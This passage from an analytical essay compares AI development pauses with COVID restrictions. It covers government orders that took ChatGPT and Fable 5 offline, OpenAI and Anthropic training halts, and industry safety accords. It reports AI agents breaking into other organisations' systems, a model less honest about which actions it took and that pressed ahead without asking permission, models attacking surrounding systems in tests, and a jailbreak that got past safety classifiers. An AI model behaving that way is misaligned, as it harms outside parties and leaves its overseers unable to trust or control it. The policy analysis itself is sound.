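In November 2022 only 40 per cent of people aged 80 and over had received three vaccine doses, and at least 8 million had received none. Du and colleagues estimate 1.41 million deaths, 0.80 million of them among over-80s. The government had also not authorised foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens, although they worked better against Omicron than the Chinese vaccines.

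The Chinese government had plenty of warning about the risks of ending zero-COVID. Omicron killed over 9,000 people in Hong Kong in early 2022, many of them old and unvaccinated. In May, Cai and colleagues projected 1.55 million deaths on the mainland if the virus spread freely, and recommended ways to reopen in stages. In September, the disease control agency called for a booster campaign as a prerequisite for a safe exit, but the government didn't act on the recommendation, according to The Hindu.

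Advisers who wanted to reopen cited Hong Kong's low rate of severe illness after July, when more people had immunity, while their opponents cited the city's deaths in the first three months of the year. Both sets of figures supported vaccinating elderly people quickly. Instead, local governments were still building quarantine centres shortly before the policy ended. Keeping the virus out may also have made vaccination harder, because elderly people in cities without it had little reason to hurry.

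Du and colleagues' comparison with Australia suggests how many deaths better preparation might have prevented. Australia had given two doses to 90 per cent of its over-60s by March 2022, and its worst 52 days of Omicron killed 137 people per million. At that rate, mainland China would have lost about 190,000 people. This figure is optimistic, because Australia's outbreak was slower and its vaccines were different, but it is far below 1.41 million.

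An AI pause would fail in the same way if developers stopped training for a year with little progress on safety research or monitoring. The pause would have delayed the danger, but developers would resume about as unprepared as when they stopped.

### Why it collapsed at once

In places where people gradually stopped distancing in 2020, governments could see compliance falling and adjust. In China, tests, health codes and barricades left people few ways to relax their compliance gradually, so discontent could build up without showing in their behaviour. Once people openly defied the rules, the authorities gave way. For example, workers at the Foxconn iPhone factory in Zhengzhou fought riot police and were then allowed to go home with compensation. Each concession gave people elsewhere more reason to defy the rules too.

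An elimination policy also loses its value abruptly once controls can no longer stop an outbreak from growing. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that the controls were still preventing 56 per cent of transmission just before the easing, but each infected person was infecting about 1.6 others, so the outbreak kept growing. The government was bearing almost the full economic cost of elimination without achieving it. In the illustrative model, this corresponds to a sudden fall in the benefit while the cost was still rising.

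Published exit conditions could have staggered China's reopening, as they did New York's. Provinces could have opened one after another as they vaccinated their old people, so that hospitals in one could help those in the next. Without such conditions, local officials had good reason to keep restrictions in place until the central government relented, and then to lift them at the same time as everyone else.

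A health official told Zheng that the plan had been to reopen more slowly, starting after the national legislature met in March 2023 and finishing before September. This would have left more time for vaccination and avoided the winter. But the plan depended on containing the virus until reopening began. Infections were doubling every five days in early November, so containment would have meant months of lockdown for much of the country.

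## Government orders that took AI models offline: Italy 2023 and the United States 2026

Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026 each forced a company to take a widely used AI model offline. Both orders worked as deployment moratoria and ended within about a month. Costs had far less time to build up than in Auckland or Shanghai, so these cases show more about how an authority lifts a restriction than about fatigue.

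### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Ten days earlier, a bug had shown some ChatGPT users other people's chat titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, didn't tell people it was doing so, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

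On 11 April the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the ban. By 30 April, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to its use in training, and ask users to confirm their age. OpenAI made these changes and restored the service on 28 April. An age-verification system and a public information campaign had later deadlines, so the ban ended before OpenAI had met every demand.

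The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the ban's effect on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also began using more tools to get around internet blocks. These workarounds may not explain the whole recovery, but people were evading the website ban within days.

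### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

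Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June officials spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model, citing an unspecified "national security threat". The formal letter arrived that evening, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

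Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body, makes such assessments.

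The government's account of the danger varied. Gizmodo reported that Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and did not mention cybersecurity. But David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that the evidence for this was unclear and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspicion with it.

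Anthropic tested the jailbreak and concluded that it was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government's response was disproportionate. Officials may have been more worried about future jailbreaks than this one, since only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the capabilities of Mythos 5.

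### How a rule about foreigners reached everyone

Export controls normally limit what companies send abroad, but the "deemed export" rule also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. The letter covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

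The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Fable 5 users receive its answers, not the model itself, and that the department had classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority more plausible, at least for the numbers that make up the model and for some dangerous outputs. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because they had not traditionally covered it. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June. Having to defend a novel legal theory in court would have given the government another reason to settle, though no official has said that it did.

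### Pressure to end the ban

Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been out for three days, but some companies had already connected it to their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to find every internal tool that called either model and disable or reroute it. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5.

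Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, give a rough idea of the lost business. Anthropic's share of use there fell from 20.7 per cent in the second week of June to 17.6 per cent in the fourth, while the Chinese GLM models went from nothing to 6.7 per cent. Anthropic would have lost some of that share anyway, because a new GLM model came out during the ban. Its share had been 19.1 per cent before Fable 5 launched, so about half of the fall reversed a recent gain.

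Investors also worried about future products. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish", since AI companies are worth less if the government can delay their best models. The article also mentions two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. If those evaluations were right, keeping Fable 5 offline gave little protection and drove customers away from American companies. Sacks had defended the order on 13 June, but by the end of the month he was warning that the United States would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

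By then the restrictions had spread to OpenAI. In late June the administration asked the company to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro also missed its promised June launch, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026), but the delay may have been unrelated to the government.

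Critics suspected favouritism because Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". Defence secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Sacks denied any connection, and an administration official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos 5. OpenAI received a request two weeks later, which makes it less likely that the order was purely a vendetta. But that request came before OpenAI's launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were using.

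### Cost or safety

A day after the ban began, Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court", Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend.

Lutnick lifted the ban in two steps, letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations on 26 June and withdrawing the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after switching it off. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access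 to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government testing.

The government probably got the fix it had asked for. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who shouldn't have them.

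The evidence that cost ended the ban is circumstantial. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that both sides wanted a quick resolution, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Complaints from investors and allies grew louder in the days before Lutnick gave way. The security explanation is also incomplete. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that good, it is hard to see why adding one classifier made the model acceptable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that even after the first step it was unclear how the company had addressed the government's concerns.

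By the government's own informal criterion, the ban ended because Anthropic had met its condition, not because the economic costs had become too high. Those costs probably explain why officials lifted it so quickly. They may also explain why officials accepted a patch for one jailbreak and some promises about future conduct, when they should have worried more about the jailbreaks nobody had found yet.

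### The White House vetting plan

The government then turned to checking models before release, a plan that predated the ban. Trump's executive order of 2 June, issued a week before Fable 5 came out, told agencies to design a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, according to Pillsbury, a law firm.

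Industry weakened the plan before Trump signed it. PPC Land (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, and that Trump delayed signing it after objections from Sacks and others. The signed order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing". Concern about cost therefore shaped this restriction before it imposed any costs.

The ban added a threat to other developers. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A person familiar with the June order had already described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

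GPT-5.6 was an early trial of this arrangement. OpenAI limited the model to approved customers for about two weeks while CAISI tested it, then released it to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as the administration giving a green light. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted", but in June another official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos 5 would need to go through the administration first.

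A single check before launch costs a company less than a recall, but repeated checks could cost more in total. Before launch, no customers depend on the model yet and the company can plan for the wait. But a company that released three such models and waited the full 30 days each time would lose 90 days of sales a year, compared with 19 days for Fable 5. Much of the wait could overlap with the company's own testing, which would make the loss much smaller.

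The administration finished the framework around the start of August and went through it with companies on 4 August, but decided to keep it private (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In July, OpenAI had confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later admitted three similar incidents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could draw on it.

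Secrecy also makes it harder to detect when a restriction is weakened. When a governor shortened a lockdown, anyone could read the new order. But if officials cut the review from 30 days to ten, or raised the threshold so that fewer models qualified, people outside the process might never find out.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) agreed on a second set of checks. The accord combines controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary; Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls it "morally binding". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*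 (2026).

The four layers require companies to pay auditors and staff, but not to delay selling their models or training new ones. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An arrangement this cheap could last for years, but mainly because it requires so little of the companies. That could change if an auditor's findings led a company to hold back a profitable model, or if the White House gave the accord legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering doing so at the time.

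Two cheaper standing checks replaced the short ban, though the government had already planned the first. The checks cover more companies than the ban did, but they are much weaker because a developer can legally decline both. The system depends on the possibility of another letter like Lutnick's.

### The two orders compared

| | Italy, 2023 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | EU privacy law | Export-control rules, in a novel use |
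| Stated danger | Misuse of personal data, no age checks | Foreign military-intelligence use; in public, cyberattacks |
| Exit condition | List of changes with a deadline | A patch, according to an adviser's post on X |
| Time offline | About four weeks | 19 days |
| Changes by the company | Privacy notice, right to object, age question | New classifier, early government access |

Both bans were short largely because, in each case, a single company could meet the conditions for lifting the ban with a few weeks of engineering. OpenAI had to add some notices and forms, and Anthropic had to train a classifier. Neither government was waiting for the danger from AI in general to fall. No company could so quickly end a pause that lasts until researchers know how to control much more capable models, so the quick end of these two disputes is little evidence of how long such a pause would hold.

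The Italian exit condition was better than the American one because it was specific, it came with a date, and outsiders could check most of it by opening the website. Anthropic had to work out in private talks what would satisfy officials, and the public still can't tell how much the patch mattered.

Italians could keep using ChatGPT by disguising their location, because it was still running everywhere else. This workaround was impossible with Fable 5 after Anthropic switched it off worldwide, but customers could move to other models, including Chinese ones beyond the reach of the order. A global shutdown makes such switching more attractive.

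Both authorities can act again. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 after its investigation, and a month later ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. DW reports that Lutnick can reimpose controls on Anthropic's models. But the strength of his threat depends on its legal basis, which a company that lost more than 19 days of sales might challenge in court.

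## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The training pauses of 2026 were voluntary, unlike the shutdown of Fable 5 in June, which a government ordered. OpenAI and Anthropic decided when to start and end their pauses, while their competitors kept training.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others went ahead without strong ones, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

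That is right only if the rivals are less careful than the company that pauses, and close enough behind to overtake it. Leading must also give a careful company some influence over the rest. Amodei argues in his November essay that it does. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works better for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

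The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic gives others a reason to race too. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate, in which case spreading them isn't worth speeding up the race. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company in second place can still get others to improve their practices, which seems to me the stronger point.

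 It means that a company which loses a few weeks of its lead by pausing would keep most of its influence.

The argument against pausing alone also applies however dangerous the models become, since OpenAI could refuse to pause because of Anthropic, Anthropic because of OpenAI, and both because of China. The argument does support a joint pause. Anthropic called for a global one in June, and Fudan University's summary of what appears to be the same document describes laboratories in several countries stopping together, under the same conditions and with verification. Anthropic thus gave up a promise it could keep alone and asked for an agreement that depends on its rivals. Amodei still wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely, but he gave no test for deciding that.

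Anthropic formally loosened its restrictions by withdrawing the pledge before it had visibly hurt the company. The prospect of falling behind was enough to prompt the withdrawal. Similarly, the UK government worried about fatigue in March 2020, before it could have set in.

### OpenAI's halts in August and September

OpenAI had a similar rule and did act on it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development when a model reached a "Critical" level of danger, so that it could work out further safeguards. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Both of OpenAI's halts also followed incidents in which its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) acted on other organisations' computer systems in ways nobody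 had asked for.

The table lists these halts with the other restrictions the two companies placed on themselves. Alignment here means getting a model to behave as people intend.

| What stopped | Why | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Incident in July, fast-rising capability | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Hardened research systems, wider monitoring |
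| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same, plus Astra's possible "Critical" rating | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment, stricter security |
| OpenAI's training of its latest models | Incidents over the summer | 11 days, 20 September to 1 October | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | For good | None |
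| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard, no incident | At least six weeks, November to January | Better security and alignment |

The first halt, at OpenAI, was only partial. OpenAI did not say it had stopped pretraining, and work on products continued. According to the Chinese business report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), Altman still expected to launch the next model soon and said the halt would affect later releases. OpenAI disclosed the halt on 18 August, after it had ended. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates its start to July.

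OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to new, more secure systems, so capability research had to wait longer. OpenAI used its pause better than China used its zero-COVID period.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run resumed on 28 August, ten days after the company had said it was on hold. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September. In the same announcement, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, the first model it had put at that level, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI cleared the model 25 days after first suspecting the danger.

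There is decent evidence that the danger had fallen. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol tried to in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI published no pass mark when it announced the hold, so outsiders can't tell whether a worse result would have prolonged it. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It may well have been making the rules stricter, but it is hard to judge whether a company has followed rules that it is still revising.

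The second halt began 23 days after the large run restarted. Condon reports that news of the halt came hours after OpenAI's 25 September disclosure of the incidents that led to it. The incidents happened in the summer, so they may predate the August safeguards. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. It restarted training on 1 October. Three weeks later, on 23 October, it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes its new offline training systems and how it had used its strongest models to attack them.

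A series of short halts may be easier to sustain than one long one, as with Auckland's lockdowns before the Delta variant. But halts like these suit dangers that engineers already know how to fix, because eleven days is long enough to repair a security system but far too short to solve a research problem.

### What the halts cost OpenAI

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the July incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a tiny sum for a company that, as 刘 notes, made an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter. The delay to research presumably cost far more, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

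The safeguards that allowed training to resume also add costs. OpenAI now monitors reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for all its stronger models. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models rather than adjust them) of the activities it covers.

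Suppose a laboratory has a fixed amount of compute and must monitor all the work it does with it. Each unit of work then takes 1.2 units of compute, and the laboratory gets through

1 / 1.2 = 83 per cent

of what it could do without monitoring. The missing 17 per cent comes to about 61 days of work a year. If only half of the compute needs monitoring, the overhead is 10 per cent and the loss is about 33 days. OpenAI's two halts lasted 25 days between them, so the monitoring could easily cost it more in a year than the halts did.

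The monitoring may nevertheless last longer than a halt would. Its cost grows only with the amount of work monitored, and the company can plan for it, whereas a halt lets rivals gain a little more ground every week.

A shortage of compute could also have made the halts cheaper than they look. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan because so many people were using Astra. A company in that position can sell the computing power that a training halt frees, which is the kind of compensation Gan's model allows for. It isn't known whether OpenAI did so.

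### A shelved model and a postponed one

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and worse about asking the user's permission before pushing ahead with tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

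OpenAI lost whatever it had spent on training the model, or at least the sales it had hoped for. But customers still had the previous Astra, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Dropping a model is much easier when the next is a few weeks away. The decision also rested on an unusually simple comparison, because it is easier to show that a model behaves worse than the last one than to decide how safe a model must be.

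Anthropic's delay came later and had no such trigger. In mid-August, days before OpenAI disclosed its first halt, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said the safeguards described in it made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By November, it had decided that its security and alignment weren't good enough to train its next generation of models. It delayed pretraining until January, mainly to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said the company would wait longer if it had to.

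Anthropic's current models remain on sale during the delay, but the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The reassignment could outlast the delay. Once those employees have new managers and projects, moving them back would take a deliberate decision, whereas everyone already expects the postponed training run to go ahead.

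When Amodei announced the delay, he named the month it would end but gave no measurable standard for ending it. If pretraining starts in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic met its higher standard or simply reached the date. A further postponement would be more informative, because it would show that Anthropic can put the standard ahead of the schedule.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. The rule is a response to concern about recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Lotz reports that Amodei regards the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit.

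At present the rule should slow research only slightly. If Anthropic finished such a model every four months, the newest one would be barred from this research for 14 days in about 122, or 11 per cent of the time, and researchers could go on using the previous one. But if AI sped up the work until a new model arrived every month, the newest model would be barred nearly half the time. The rule would therefore slow research most when self-improvement was fastest, which is when the rule would be most needed and when Anthropic would have the strongest commercial reason to drop it.

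### Calls for a joint slowdown

While OpenAI and Anthropic restricted themselves in small ways, people at both companies campaigned for a collective slowdown. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics accused them of being naive about China, virtue signalling and trying to shape regulation in their own favour, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Some also objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

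That last objection is only partly fair, because an employee who signs a letter can't halt a training run, and a company that halts one can't make its competitors do the same. But Amodei runs a company, and that company had withdrawn its pledge to pause five months earlier.

The calls became more specific in September. On 11 September, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, endorsed pacing. Kanchwala,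 in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said pacing did not mean stopping.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first of his three steps without waiting for anyone else, and the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Their access could matter for the training delay because it makes them much better able than the public to notice if a team quietly starts early.

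On 30 November both companies published again. Amodei outlined legislation. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Under the proposal, the limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, because a threshold that a developer can't pass without evidence is a limit if somebody else judges the evidence, though Downes has a point if the developer judges it.

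The Rundown AI similarly criticized an earlier call for restraint that OpenAI and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made. It argued that a workable agreement would need conditions for stopping and restarting, a definition of the activities covered, rules about evidence and someone with authority to decide. OpenAI's own halts had only some of these. The leadership of a single company can fill such gaps as it goes along, which rivals who distrust each other can't do.

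President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. Two days after Amodei's September essay, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Later that month he agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. He argued that rivals wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China.

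### The antitrust obstacle

Without the government, the companies would have to agree on a pause among themselves, which is risky under US antitrust law. The law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they supply. If the leading laboratories agreed to train weaker models or release them later, customers could argue that they had broken this rule, whatever their motive. A company that pauses on its own doesn't have this problem, but Anthropic says a lone pause does little good and wants a joint one.

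On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

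Publicly supporting a slowdown is not the same as agreeing to carry one out, and the plaintiffs will also have to explain why the defendants kept releasing new models. But even a weak case can make company lawyers nervous about a meeting. Most antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators (US Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Their caution is understandable, because an exemption for safety could also protect companies that wanted to delay products for profit. A law requiring all the companies to slow down would avoid the need for a private agreement.

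### Whether the companies slowed down

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced the delay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Fable 5.2 was a substantial update. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that evaluators judged 41.3 per cent of the model's results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, at least as good as a professional's, against about 21 per cent for the company's Opus 5.5.

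People who think the companies are really slowing down can argue that pacing still allows new releases. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, Axios reports. By that definition, releasing a new model in November is consistent with pacing if the model met the standard. The best evidence that the companies are slowing down is that OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of its planned launch. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay, also points out that the company is taking several other costly steps, including moving researchers to safety work.

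Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Employees who can easily find work elsewhere put pressure on a company to keep a restriction, and the governors who reopened in 2020 faced no close equivalent. Semafor offers a more commercial explanation, that "Safety is the product" and OpenAI can't survive by selling unreliable models. If so, self-restraint should last as long as customers punish unreliability, but it would not protect anyone from dangers that customers don't notice or don't bear.

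In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). This was around the time of the first halt, while the largest run was still on hold. The figure supports the sceptics, because it suggests that research carried on in other forms. If researchers turned to smaller experiments because they couldn't do the large run, that was evasion by substitution. But the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its own rule, since it counts experiments of any size and some of them were probably safety tests.

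Outsiders also have to trust much of what the companies say. 刘 quotes commentators who wondered whether "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders can't tell the two apart. There is no evidence that this happened in 2026.

The November releases are weaker evidence for either side than they seem, because both models came from training that began before Anthropic's delay, so the delay can't have held them back. Its effect will show only when the next generation comes out, and even then it will have to be measured against a release date that nobody published. The record shows only that the companies held back particular training runs and one model for a few weeks at a time while continuing to release more capable models. Freedman said that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify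 alignment internally.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December the US government asked for a much narrower pause. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages, and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in their research. Digg summarised the report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

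They responded on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. These measures give the agency some of what it wanted, since they limit who can see and use the results, but the companies remain free to look for more weaknesses.

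A pause on cryptography research alone should cost far less than a pause on training, because neither company depends on that research for its income. But it would be harder to define, because a model that gets better at mathematics in general will probably also get better at breaking codes, even if nobody sets it to work on them.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause would also delay the people trying to replace the vulnerable systems, which could leave those systems exposed for longer if researchers elsewhere were about to find the same weaknesses. But if OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of everyone else, a few months of silence would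 give banks and governments time to change their systems before an attacker caught up.

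## Limits on computing power: data-centre moratoria and chip export controls

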